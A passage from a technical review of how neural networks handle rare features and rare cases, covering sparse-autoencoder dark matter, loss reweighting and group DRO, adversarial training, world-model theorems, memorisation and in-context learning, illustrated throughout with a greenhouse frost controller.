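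In the middle layers, the linear part of the error shrank as the dictionary grew, while the nonlinear part stayed about the same over several orders of magnitude of dictionary size. Larger SAEs also mostly had high errors on the same tokens as smaller ones. The researchers then trained new SAEs on each part of the error. The SAE trained on the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, against 54% for the linear part, and its latents were somewhat harder to interpret. These differences are small but are consistent with the nonlinear part containing fewer unlearned features. The nonlinear part affects the model's predictions about as much as its size would suggest, so it isn't harmless noise.

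The amount of dark matter is therefore a poor guide to how many rare features are missing. Some of it will probably remain however large the dictionary gets, and a great many missing features can add only a tiny error. Suppose an SAE misses a million features that each occur on one token in 100 million, and that about 100 features of equal strength make up each activation. Only one token in a hundred then contains a missing feature, and the missing features together account for about 0.01% of the variance.

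### Autoencoders for rare subjects

If a general SAE misses features because they seldom occur in its training data, training it on more text about the relevant subject should help. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, started with a general SAE for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and about 9,200 tokens from physics papers. They searched a large web corpus for similar text, collected 13.9 million tokens and continued training the SAE on them.

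For comparison, the researchers continued training the same SAE on the whole corpus. With the same number of active latents, replacing the model's activations with the specialised SAE's reconstructions harmed predictions on physics text less than using the general SAE's. The specialised SAE's latents also covered a larger share of rare physics tokens. The language model was the same throughout, so it already had information that the general SAE had missed.

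Another test used a classifier that had learned to tell professors from nurses by gender, because all the professors in its training data were men and all the nurses were women. The researchers removed latents linked to gender and measured accuracy separately for male and female professors and nurses. Accuracy in the worst group was 76.0% with the general SAE and 88.5% with the specialised one. Retraining the classifier nearly closed the gap (89.0% against 89.5%), except when they cut both dictionaries to an eighth of their width (57.1% against 88.5%). Gender and nursing are not rare concepts, so this result is better evidence about small dictionaries than about rare features.

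Muhamed and colleagues also tried an objective that gives more weight to the examples with the largest errors. On a small model trained on children's stories, it reduced the error on rare tokens but slightly raised the average error.

### An error measure that ignores frequency

Reconstruction error barely registers a missing rare feature, so it can't show whether an SAE has found the rare features. Wang, Quach and colleagues propose a frequency-invariant error for artificial data, where the true features are known. They match each true feature j to the latent with the most similar direction, allowing each latent only one match. Let cⱼ be the feature's true contribution to an activation and ĉⱼ the contribution of the matched latent. Then

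rⱼ = (mean of ‖cⱼ − ĉⱼ‖²) / (mean of ‖cⱼ‖²),

where both means cover only the samples in which feature j is present. The frequency-invariant error is the average of rⱼ over all features. A perfectly recovered feature scores 0, and a feature whose latent never activates scores 1. Scores can go above 1 if the latent does worse than nothing.

In the greenhouse example, the SAE with latents for mild and hot days leaves 0.1% of the activation energy unexplained, but its frequency-invariant error is 0.33 because it misses one feature out of three.

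The researchers tested the frequency-invariant error on 32 features in 16 dimensions, with three active in each sample and frequencies that followed Zipf's law with a range of exponents. They trained several types of SAE and compared the learned directions with the true ones. The frequency-invariant error was a much better predictor of how well the directions matched than the reconstruction error was. Some of this agreement is built in, since the frequency-invariant error and the direction match both compare each feature with its matched latent.

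Nobody can compute this measure for a language model, because it requires knowing the true features. It is also still an average, so an SAE that misses one feature in a thousand and recovers the rest perfectly scores 0.001. A worst-case measure would use the largest rⱼ instead.

### What a missing latent shows

A missing latent is evidence that the model lacks a feature only if the SAE would probably have learned a latent for a feature that frequent. With 12 million live latents, a concept that occurs once in 100,000 tokens is about 120 times more frequent than the 50% threshold, so a missing latent would be surprising. For a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens, we would expect no latent whether or not the model has the feature.

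Even a surprising gap in an autoencoder's latents may not mean that the model lacks the feature. Templeton and colleagues point out that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" could together specify New York City, so the city may not need its own latent. Absorption can also stop a latent from activating on the cases someone checks.

Other tests can narrow down the cause. Asking the model about a concept can show whether the model has learned it, as with the London boroughs. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations from labelled examples, can detect a concept that has no latent. Chanin and colleagues cite a study in which such probes outperformed SAEs at detecting concepts, even with very few examples. A successful probe shows that the information is in the activations, but not that the model uses it. A third test is to continue training the SAE on text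 rich in the concept. If a latent then appears, the original SAE had probably missed the feature. If none appears, the model may lack the feature or may represent it in a form that latents don't capture well.

The most direct test of the greenhouse controller is to give it the readings from a frost day and check whether it turns on the heating.

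## Changing the training objective to favour rare cases

If a skill's place in the learning order depends on its weight in the expected loss, changing the weight should change the order. Replacing each share pₖ with a chosen weight wₖ gives a new objective,

L_w(θ) = Σₖ wₖℓₖ(θ),

where the weights again add up to 1. In the greenhouse, equal weights would make frost count as much as mild weather.

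### Oversampling and reweighting

Oversampling draws examples of kind k with probability wₖ, so the network sees the same few rare examples many times. Reweighting keeps the original sampling and multiplies the loss on each example of kind k by wₖ/pₖ. According to *Data augmentation for the generalizability and transportability of fairness* (2026), the two methods have the same expected objective.

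Individual training steps differ a great deal, however. Suppose the weights are equal and each batch has 100 days. With reweighting, most batches still contain no frost day, and the loss on any that appears is multiplied by 333. With oversampling, every batch contains about 33 frost days. Because Adam limits the size of each step, it probably learns more when frost days appear in every batch.

Both methods distort the network's probabilities. Suppose one day in a thousand has frost, and a sensor reading is ten times as likely on a frost day as on any other day. The correct probability of frost given that reading is about 1%, but a network trained on data that is half frost days would estimate 91%. The same paper cites studies in which oversampling the less common outcome led models to overestimate its risk.

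Subsampling balances the data by discarding common examples. Of 100,000 greenhouse days, only 300 would remain.

### Minimising the loss of the worst group

Equal weights do not guarantee equal losses, because some kinds of example are harder than others. Sagawa and colleagues therefore let the losses determine the weights. Their method, group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), minimises the largest of the groups' average losses:

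min_θ max_g ℓ_g(θ) = min_θ max_q Σ_g q_g ℓ_g(θ).

Here q is a list of group weights that add up to 1, and the worst q puts all the weight on one group. The shares pₖ no longer appear in the objective.

At each training step, the algorithm draws an example from a group g and multiplies that group's weight, q_g, by exp(η_q·ℓ), where ℓ is the loss on the example and η_q sets how fast the weights change. It rescales the weights to add up to 1, then takes a gradient step on the network's parameters, scaled by q_g. Suppose the greenhouse controller has a loss of 0.1 on mild and hot days and 1 on frost days, and the three weights start out equal. With η_q = 0.1 and no change in the losses, ten updates for each group raise the weight on frost from 33% to 55%. Once the frost loss falls below the others, their weights start to catch up. An earlier algorithm put all the weight on the worst group at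 each step, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings.

If the loss is convex, and so has no separate valleys, suitable fixed weights always exist, and finding them would make the second update unnecessary. Neural network losses are not convex, so such weights may not exist. In the paper's example with two data points, the best worst-case loss is 0.6, but every choice of fixed weights leads to a solution with a worst-case loss of 1.

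They compared three training methods on the bird photographs and two larger datasets. In CelebA, the task is to identify a celebrity's hair colour, and blond men are the rarest group. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the rarest group is pairs in which the second sentence contains a negation but still follows from the first. The table gives each method's test accuracy on the group where that accuracy was lowest.

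| Dataset | Rarest group in training | Average loss | Equal sampling of groups | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 56 of 4,795 | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 1,387 of 162,770 | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 1,521 of 206,175 | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Group DRO lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points compared with ordinary training. On MultiNLI, equal sampling did worse than no correction, apparently because fitting the rare group made the network worse on the others.

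Group DRO needs a group label for every training example. Protecting the network against every distribution close to the training data needs no labels, but Sagawa and colleagues note that this can prepare the network for implausible cases. With group DRO, a disturbance that has no group of its own gets no weight of its own. If a sensor fails on one mild day in 10,000, those days belong to the mild group and get a ten-thousandth of the weight in its loss. Group DRO would treat the failure almost exactly as ordinary training does, and a disturbance that never occurs in the training data gets no weight under either method.

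Even when the cases have been listed, the way they are divided into groups also matters. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) compared several ways of dividing four datasets into groups. Compared with a network trained without them, group DRO and resampling raised worst-group accuracy under some divisions and lowered it under others.

### Why weights fade in networks that fit everything

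Fixed loss weights can lose their effect in large networks. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained a network to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 images of each, and weighted one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. Early in training, the weights clearly changed the share of test images that the network classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, the effect had disappeared for most weights. The same happened when they trained BERT, an early language model, to judge whether two sentences mean the same, but only after more than 100 passes, and people usually train BERT on such a task for three or four.

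The shape of the loss explains the fading. Let m be an example's margin, which measures how strongly the network favours the right answer. For a well-classified example, the usual classification loss is about e^(−m), and a weight w turns it into

w·e^(−m) = e^(−(m − ln w)).

Giving an example a weight of 256 acts like reducing its margin by ln 256, or about 5.5. If a network classifies every training example correctly, it can keep lowering the loss by scaling up its parameters, which also scales up the margins. A shift of 5.5 matters when margins are around 10 but hardly matters when they are around 1,000. In the long run, the boundary between the classes approaches the one with the widest gap to the nearest examples on either side. That boundary depends on where the examples lie, not on their weights. Subsampling removes examples, so it can still move the boundary, and it did in Byrd and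 Lipton's experiments.

The argument is a proof only for linear networks, and even there the influence of the importance weights fades slowly. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) showed that the upper bound on the distance to the widest-gap boundary shrinks only as 1/log t, where t is the number of steps, so going from a thousand steps to a million halves it. Until training gets close to that boundary, the weights affect how fast it converges, and it converges faster if they are larger on examples near the boundary. If no boundary separates the classes perfectly, the weights keep their influence on the part of the data that the network can't separate.

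Weighting training examples differently matters when a network must fit some at the expense of others, so the weights lose their effect if it can fit them all. Language models usually can't do so during their main training, because the next token is often unpredictable and the loss never gets close to zero. Weights should therefore still have an effect there, and Wang and colleagues did improve the training of language models by using the distribution of token learning times.

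For classifiers, one remedy is to stop the network from fitting all the training data. Byrd and Lipton found that a penalty on large parameters restored some of the effect of the weights, while dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. They objected that the effect of the weights then depends on the strength of the penalty, which nobody has a principled way to choose.

Sagawa and colleagues found that group DRO also needs a stronger penalty or early stopping. On CelebA with default settings, its worst-group accuracy was 41.1%, the same as ordinary training. A much stronger penalty raised it to 86.7%, against 37.8% for ordinary training, and early stopping raised it to 88.3%, against 25.0%. On MultiNLI only early stopping helped. Even with the penalty, accuracy on the rarest bird group was 15.4 points lower on new images than on training images, compared with 1.0 point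 lower for the largest group. Adding a term proportional to 1/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's number of examples, raised worst-group accuracy on the bird images from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

The other remedy is to change the loss. Wang (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, attributes the failure of importance weighting in these classifiers to losses that fall exponentially with the margin m, and proposes a loss that falls as a power of the margin, such as m^(−α). Multiplying this loss by a weight w has the same effect as dividing the margin by w^(1/α), and this relative change does not shrink as the parameters scale up. Test accuracy was up to 9% better than with the reweighted standard loss.

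### Recent results, including language models

Recent work suggests that an ordinary network has often learned what it needs for the rare groups but makes poor use of it. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, studied training a network in the ordinary way, then replacing its last layer with a new one trained on held-out data. Earlier researchers had reported that this helped rare groups even when the held-out data was as unbalanced as the training data. Hill and colleagues varied the balance of both sets and found that retraining helped only when the held-out set was better balanced. On CelebA, reweighting the classes while training the whole network gave very poor worst-group accuracy, but retraining only the last layer on balanced classes matched the best method. The earlier layers must therefore have contained the information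 needed for the rare group. In such cases the network does not lack the capacity for the rare skill, and changing the training data for a single layer is enough.

*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) describes a 2024 finding that fine-tuning a pre-trained model on a small balanced dataset can make it much more robust than fine-tuning it on a large unbalanced one. Favouring minority groups too strongly, however, can reduce accuracy even for the worst-performing group. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (2025) reports tests on three image datasets with a setting that controls how strongly minority groups are favoured. As the setting rose, average accuracy fell steadily, while worst-group accuracy peaked in the middle of the range, near the value that theory predicts.

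In language models, the groups can be sources of text, languages or levels of difficulty. DoReMi (2023) runs group DRO on a small model to choose how much text from each source a larger model should train on. *CTC-DRO* (2025) adapts group DRO to narrow the gaps between languages in speech recognition. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) sorts prompts by difficulty and trains most heavily on the group where the model does worst.

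All of these methods are vulnerable to noise. If one group of text consists of coin tosses, its loss cannot fall below 1 bit per toss. Once every other group has a lower loss, the algorithm keeps moving weight to the coin tosses, even though there is nothing to learn from them. *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) cites a 2021 remedy that discards a fraction of the examples with the highest losses. But rare cases that the network has not yet learned also have high losses, so the remedy may discard the examples these methods are meant to favour.

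### The price at a fixed size

In the linear model of Huang and colleagues, a network of width N keeps the N features with the largest utilities. Replacing the frequencies with weights changes the utilities, which can bring a rare feature into that set. If the network has no spare room, the rare feature replaces the one with the lowest utility.

In the earlier example, the common task makes up 99% of the data and its j-th feature has strength 1/j², while the rare task has one feature of strength 1. The table shows how much weight the rare task needs before the network learns it, and how the expected loss on the original data changes.

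| Width | Weight the rare task needs | Expected loss without reweighting | Expected loss with the rare feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 50% | 0.648 | 1.628 |
| 3 | over 10% | 0.291 | 0.391 |
| 9 | over 1.2% | 0.114 | 0.116 |
| 10 | 1% (no change) | 0.104 | 0.104 |

Reweighting the training objective to favour a rare task raises expected loss by the difference between the utility of the weakest common feature in the network and that of the rare feature, both measured at the original frequencies. This increase shrinks as the network gets wider and reaches zero at the critical width, where ordinary training already favours the rare feature. At width 9, reweighting raises expected loss by 2% and lowers the rare task's loss from 1 to 0. Beyond the critical width, it changes only how fast the network learns the rare task. Huang and colleagues suggest that raising a task's frequency may be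 a more efficient way to teach it than building a larger model.

A worst-case objective can also lead to a poor choice of skills when the network's size is fixed. The greenhouse controller with room for two skills has a worst-case loss of 1 whichever skill it lacks. Group DRO therefore scores a controller that fails on frost the same as one that fails on mild days, although the second fails 900 times as often.

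### Adversarial training and the number of features

Adversarial training uses a different kind of worst case. Instead of looking for the worst group, it looks for the worst small change to each input:

min_θ E[max ℓ(θ; x + δ)],

where E is the average over training inputs x, and the maximum covers all changes δ whose length is at most ε. The average over x remains, so a rare input still counts only in proportion to its frequency.

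Superposition can make a network more vulnerable to small, deliberately harmful changes to its input, because the effects of overlapping features add up. Suppose 100 other features each overlap a target feature by 0.1. Raising each of them by 0.01 shifts the target's output by 0.1, ten times the change in any one of them. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this link in the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, with 100 features in 20 dimensions. As features became rarer, the networks packed more of them into each dimension and became more vulnerable, except for a dip in vulnerability where the features formed antipodal pairs.

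Rarer features also change the inputs, so this comparison alone can't isolate the effect of superposition. Gorton and Lewis therefore trained other networks on a mixture of clean and attacked inputs. At the same feature frequency, these networks stored fewer features per dimension and were less vulnerable to attack than networks with ordinary training. In the examples they examined closely, the ordinary networks had about twice as much interference.

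The evidence from real networks is weaker, because nobody can measure superposition in them directly. Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on ResNet18, an image classifier, and found that the activations of adversarially trained versions were easier to reconstruct with the same number of active latents. They take this as a sign of less superposition, but activations that vary mainly along a few strong directions would also be easier to reconstruct. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that superposition may be only one of several causes of adversarial vulnerability.

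*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) argues that adversarial training reduces superposition by making networks drop the features that small changes can easily disrupt. In the same toy model, 30 of the 100 features had values up to 6, and the other 70 had values up to 0.2. At all four frequencies tested, from 0.10 to 0.22, the adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 weak features. The network with ordinary training dropped none at the two lowest frequencies.

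His data made this outcome very likely. He set the size of the attack to a tenth of the average input length, which is at least 0.9 here, or more than four times the largest value of a weak feature. An attack could therefore create or erase any weak feature. The result shows that adversarial training drops features that are small compared with the attack, but it does not show how the training affects strong, rare features.

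The network with one dimension and two features suggests an answer. If it stores the features with weights +1 and −1, an attack of length δ can split its change between them and shift the output by √2·δ, for a squared error of 2δ². If it drops feature 2, only changes to feature 1 matter and the error is δ². Storing feature 2 therefore adds δ² to the loss on nearly every input, including those where the feature is absent. Dropping it adds an average of 1/3, but only when it is present. If we ignore inputs with both features, storing feature 2 pays only when

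p₂ > 3δ².

With δ = 0.1, the network should drop feature 2 if fewer than 3% of inputs contain it. Under ordinary training, p₂ cancelled out, and the network kept the feature however rare it was. A bias or smaller weights would change the threshold. Neither toy study tested the prediction, because all the features in any one network were equally frequent. If the prediction holds more generally, adversarial training makes a network keep fewer features and drop the rare ones first. A greenhouse controller trained to withstand small errors in its sensor readings would then be more likely to lack a response to frost than one trained on clean readings.

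## What handles a rare disturbance at a given scale

Several theorems state what a controller must contain if it succeeds. If they applied to trained networks, a network that does well would need some internal counterpart of every disturbance it might face, including rare ones such as frost. Whether they apply depends on the range of conditions under which the network must succeed.

### Theorems that infer structure from success

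The oldest of these theorems comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and organisms. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, considered a regulator that responds to a system's state to keep some outcome steady. They measured success by the entropy of the outcome, which is zero when the outcome is always the same. They concluded that the simplest regulator that minimizes this entropy must mirror the structure of the system.

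A regulator reaches the minimum entropy only if it handles every state that has a probability above zero, because any variation left in the outcome raises the entropy. A rare state adds very little, however. If the greenhouse controller keeps the crop alive on 999 days out of 1,000 and loses it to frost on the other, the entropy of the outcome is about 0.011 bits, so the controller can ignore frost and still come close to the minimum.

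The theorem is also weaker than its title suggests. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, point out that it covers only good regulators without unnecessary complexity. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, object that the supposed model can be a constant function, which assigns the same action to every state.

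Virgo and colleagues offer a repaired theorem. They count an agent as a good regulator if, from at least some starting states, it and its environment stay within a set of good states forever. An observer can then always interpret the agent as having beliefs about its environment, though these beliefs may be trivial. The agent has to succeed only from the chosen starting states, which can exclude states that lead to a killing frost.

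The internal model principle, which Francis and Wonham proved for linear systems in 1976, is stricter. It concerns perfect regulation, meaning that the error goes to zero for every signal in a given class, such as all constant heat losses. In Wonham's (2018) summary, a controller that responds to its own error and regulates perfectly must contain an internal model, and a controller that regulates perfectly even when the system's parameters shift a little must have both error feedback and an internal model. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) describes the internal model as a dynamical copy of whatever generates the signals.

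A greenhouse that loses heat at a constant rate shows why. Once the error is zero, the controller receives no input, but the heater must keep running to balance the loss. The controller therefore has to produce a constant output without any input, which it can do with an integrator, a running sum of past errors. To cancel a daily temperature cycle, it would need an oscillator with a period of 24 hours. This reasoning doesn't depend on how often each signal occurs, but it does require the error to be exactly zero. A controller with no model can still keep the error small. If a heat loss would cool the greenhouse by 5 degrees and the controller heats in proportion to the error, with a gain of 9, the remaining error is 5/(1 + 9), or half a degree.

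Two more recent theorems allow for imperfect agents by using regret, which is how far an agent falls short of the best possible performance. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers agents whose decisions do not affect the environment, such as classifiers. It changes the environment through local interventions, which set or shift one variable without regard to the others, such as adding ten degrees to the outside temperature or jamming a sensor at one reading. If the agent knows which intervention occurred and has regret of at most δ after each one, its choices determine an approximate causal model of the environment for almost all such tasks. The model's errors grow in proportion to δ when δ is small.

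Success must cover every mixture of local interventions, whether or not any of them occurred in training.

Richens and colleagues instead kept the environment fixed and varied the goals. Their agent must do nearly as well as the best possible agent on every goal with up to n successive steps. To read off a model, they give the agent either-or goals. In the greenhouse, the agent would have to turn on the heater on n frosty nights, and would commit beforehand to one of two outcomes: the heater keeps the crop warm at most k times, or more than k times. The value of k at which the agent switches its bet reveals how reliable the heater is. If the true probability of a transition is P and the agent's failure rate relative to the best agent is at most δ, the error in the recovered probability is at most

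√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The theorem's error bound is no looser for rare states. The goals have no deadline, so the agent has to return to the frosty nights n times, however long that takes. But the bound can be too loose to show that the agent has learned a rare transition. Suppose a clear evening leads to frost with probability 0.001. For a perfect agent with n = 101, the bound is about 0.0045, so a model that gives frost a probability of zero is still within it. The bound falls to half the true probability only when n is about 8,000. Richens and colleagues note that agents with limited horizons or some regret need not learn low-probability transitions.

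*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose partly at random and do not see the full state. It also reduces the number of goals the agent must handle, but the agent still has to do well on every goal in the smaller set.

Even when their conditions hold, these results don't identify the mechanism inside the agent. Richens and colleagues recover the model from the agent's choices alone, and stress that the agent doesn't have to use it for planning. An agent with a list of memorised answers would pass the test just as well as one with a circuit for simulating the weather.

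### What a low average guarantees for one disturbance

The case against applying these theorems to an ordinary trained network has three premises:

1. The theorem assumes success on every disturbance in some class.
2. Training bounds only the average excess loss, e, where excess loss is the loss above the lowest achievable on each kind of case.
3. Excess losses are never negative, so the excess loss on a disturbance with frequency p is bounded only by e/p.

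Suppose e = 0.001 and the largest tolerable excess loss on any disturbance is 0.1. Then the guarantee doesn't cover disturbances with a frequency below 0.01. The table shows what it would take to extend it to rarer ones. The last column assumes unlimited data and an excess loss that falls as a power of the number of parameters, with the exponent of 0.46 that Huang and colleagues quote.

| Frequency p | Bound on excess loss when e = 0.001 | e needed to guarantee 0.1 | Parameters needed, relative to now |
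|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.0001 | about 150 times |
| 0.0001 | 10 | 0.00001 | about 22,000 times |
| 0.000001 | 1,000 | 0.0000001 | about 500 million times |

With the Pythia exponent of 0.083, extending the guarantee to disturbances ten times rarer would take about a trillion times as many parameters.

By the same reasoning, the kinds of case on which the network fails, with an excess loss above 0.1, can make up at most 1% of the data. In a long-tailed distribution, that 1% can still include a great many kinds. In a Zipf distribution over 50,000 words, for example, the rarest 5,400 or so make up the last 1% of the text, and a network could fail on all of them without exceeding the limit on average excess loss.

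Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves the closest published form of this bound. His agent bets on whether some event will follow a given series of actions, and its bets can depend on the past only through its memory. The tests fall into blocks, and block i makes up a share pᵢ of them. Nayebi asks how often the memory merges two histories that call for opposite bets, where the right bet has a probability of at least ½ + γ. If the average regret is δ, the chance of such a merger within block i is at most

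2δ/(pᵢc), where c = 4γ/(1 + 2γ).

With δ = 0.001 and γ = 0.25, the bound is 0.003/pᵢ. For a block with 1% of the tests, it allows the memory to merge up to 30% of the cases that matter. Below 0.3% of the tests, the bound exceeds 1 and doesn't constrain the memory. Nayebi adds that no theorem of this type can show that an agent must make a distinction that its goals never test.

In an experiment by Richens and colleagues, agents that did well on average yielded a model that was accurate on average. The agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. However long they trained, they failed completely on some goals, so they didn't meet the premise of the researchers' theorem. The model recovered from them still had a low average error, which shrank with longer goals at the rate the theorem gives. But this environment has 2,000 possible transitions, so an average error of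 0.01 would allow 20 of them to be completely wrong.

Changing the training is one way to challenge the second premise while keeping the theorems. Group DRO, for instance, limits the loss on each listed group, but it doesn't protect against a disturbance that nobody has listed. The third premise gives only a worst case. A low average allows a result as bad as e/p on frost, but most networks with that average may do much better. How much better depends on what inside the network responds to frost.

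### A mechanism of its own, or a shared direction

The response closest to what the theorems suggest is a mechanism that serves only the disturbance, such as units that detect frost and turn on the heating. A larger network is more likely to develop one, since the critical width for a rare skill depends on which other skills compete for the network's capacity. The training data must also contain enough frost days, and training must last long enough for the network to learn from them.

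Researchers could test for such a mechanism by switching off the units most active on frost days. If the controller then fails on frost days and behaves as before on other days, those units are a dedicated mechanism.

The network may instead store frost as a feature that overlaps others. It responds correctly when frost occurs alone but makes errors when other features are also active. Widening the network also reduces these errors, but gradually, with no threshold.

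A dedicated mechanism and an overlapping feature can look the same on ordinary frost days. They should behave differently when researchers combine frost with other rare conditions, such as a faulty sensor and a vent that is stuck open. A dedicated mechanism should keep working, while the error of an overlapping feature should grow with the number of other active features. Switching off the direction it shares with other features should also damage responses unrelated to frost. Researchers have to construct the combined cases themselves because they are so rare. If frost has a frequency of 0.001 and a stuck vent 0.0001, and they are independent, both occur on one day in ten million.

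### A general mechanism learned on common cases

A controller that heats according to the gap between the measured and the target temperature may handle frost without having been trained on it, provided that the heater is strong enough, because it can learn the rule on mild days. Likewise, under the internal model principle, one integrator cancels every constant heat loss, whether common or rare. What matters is therefore how often the mechanism is used, not how often the disturbance occurs. The e/p bound is far too pessimistic here, because learning the rule reduces the loss on both mild and frosty days.

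Such mechanisms should appear early in training and in fairly small networks, because so many examples require them. Badhe and colleagues cite work by Barron and White which found that models with limited capacity tended to extract rules, while larger models used their extra parameters to store facts and became worse at extending the rules. Making a network larger may therefore replace a general response with a set of specific ones.

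General mechanisms fail when a rare case requires something the common cases don't teach. Badhe and colleagues describe language models that do well on standard bar exam questions but invent answers about local statutes. Legal reasoning carries over from common cases, but nobody can deduce the text of an obscure statute from it. The failure is worse when the general rule gives the wrong answer. If a blocked valve makes the heater draw cold air into the greenhouse, a controller that responds to the temperature gap will cool the greenhouse further as the temperature falls. In Sabatelli's experiment, too, the network applied its rule most completely to the rarest exceptions.

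The test is to train a second network from scratch on the same data with the frost days removed. If it handles frost as well as the original, the response comes from a general mechanism. Kandpal and colleagues ran a similar test with facts, and accuracy dropped sharply, so the model could not work out the answers from the rest of its training text.

### A memorised exception

A network can also store the right response to a few particular examples. Vitaly Feldman's *Does Learning Require Memorization?* explains why this can be the best strategy even when the only goal is to perform well on new data. The argument depends on kinds of example that appear exactly once in the training set.

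Suppose a training set has 1,000 examples, drawn from 100 kinds that each have a frequency of one in 1,000 and 900,000 kinds that each have a frequency of one in a million. About 936 kinds will then appear exactly once. About 37 of these are of the more frequent sort and are likely to matter again, while the other 899 will hardly ever recur. The learner can't tell them apart. If it ignores all 936, and gets them wrong as a result, its error on new data rises by about 3.8 percentage points, almost entirely because of the 37. If every kind had a frequency of one in a million, ignoring the kinds that appeared once would add only 0.1 points. Memorising everything helps when the data have a long tail, because some examples that look like accidents are rare cases that will recur.

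By Feldman's theorem, each failure to fit an example that is the only one of its kind in the training set raises generalization error, on average, by the expected frequency of such a kind, here about one in 25,000.

*Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studies training that makes memorisation difficult. Differentially private training limits how much any single example can influence the network, to prevent outsiders from recovering personal data from it. It shortens any example's gradient that exceeds a maximum length, then adds random noise to the sum of the gradients.

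The researchers trained small classifiers on handwritten digits (MNIST) and on photographs of objects (CIFAR-10), with and without this privacy protection. They counted a test image as atypical if removing it would noticeably change the variation within its class. The classifiers trained without privacy were about equally accurate on typical and atypical images, while those trained with it were markedly less accurate on the atypical ones. On artificial data, the researchers also tracked how closely the network's weights matched patterns specific to individual examples. Private training strongly suppressed this match, and privately trained networks did badly when the signal common to all examples of a class was weak.

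These results fit Feldman's argument, but they don't establish it for real images. Atypical images may just be harder, and any training method that makes a network worse might reduce accuracy on them most. Comparing private training with ordinary training stopped early at the same average accuracy would help separate the two explanations. The paper's theory compares upper bounds on the errors, and a higher upper bound does not prove a higher error.

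A memorised response may not work on new cases. Sagawa and colleagues' bird classifier, for example, fitted its few training images of waterbirds on land perfectly but did poorly on new ones.

A larger network and more passes through the data favour memorisation, because the network needs room and time to fit single examples. More data lowers the frequency at which memorisation becomes useful. To test for memorisation under Feldman's definition, researchers train many networks with a particular example and many without it, and compare how often each group gets that example right. For frost, they would remove a single frost day from the training data and check the response to a near copy of that day and to a frost with different readings. If the removal worsens only the response to the near copy, and the network did not handle the other frost even when trained on that day, it had memorised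 the day.

### Adaptation within the context

The responses described so far come from the network's parameters, which stay fixed after training. A network that receives a history of recent events can also compute a response from that history. Language models do this when a prompt contains a few solved examples, and researchers call this in-context learning.

A long tail of rare classes can teach a network to learn from context. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained networks on sequences of labeled handwritten characters followed by one more character to label. They tested in-context learning with new characters whose labels were assigned afresh in each sequence, so that only the context could supply the answer. They tested what the network had stored by asking about familiar characters that were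 missing from the context.

In-context learning emerged when the training data contained many classes that were each rare overall but tended to recur within a sequence. With a few common classes, the networks stored the labels in their parameters instead. When class frequencies followed Zipf's law with an exponent near 1, as in many natural languages, one network could do both.

One way to understand this is by how often each skill is useful. The network has few chances to store any one rare label, but looking up a label in the context helps with all of them. On this view, in-context learning is a general mechanism that is often useful because there are many rare labels.

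The ability does not always last. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) used a similar task in which the network could succeed either by using the context or by storing the labels. In-context learning emerged first and then faded as training continued, while the training loss kept falling. A penalty on large parameters helped to preserve in-context learning. Further training can therefore remove a network's ability to handle new cases without any sign of this in the training loss. It is less clear whether this happens in large language models, because text keeps introducing new names and facts that a model can't have stored.

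Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, prove a necessity theorem for this kind of adaptation. Their agent acts in one of several environments and isn't told which. Suppose two greenhouses give the same thermometer reading, but one has a leaking roof and needs a different heater setting. An agent that does nearly as well as possible in both must have something different in its memory when it reaches that reading. Let ε be the largest regret in either greenhouse, ρ the minimum chance of reaching the reading, and Δ the loss from choosing the wrong setting. Ignoring the discount on later rewards, the two distributions of memory contents must differ by at least

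1 − 2ε/(ρΔ),

on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. If ε = 0.05 and ρ = Δ = 1, the difference is at least 0.9.

The theorem requires low regret in every environment, so premise 1 applies again. If one greenhouse in a thousand has a leaking roof and training only bounds the average regret at 0.001, the regret in the leaking greenhouse can be as high as 1. The lower bound then falls to zero, so the theorem no longer implies that the agent remembers anything about the roof.

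Retrieval adds documents from outside the network to the context, and it helped most with rare facts in Kandpal and colleagues' tests. Putting the facts of a case into the context may not be enough, however. Badhe and colleagues cite a study in which openly available models missed about 60% of rare diseases even though the prompt listed the patient's symptoms. The model still has to know the link between the symptoms and the disease or find it in a document.

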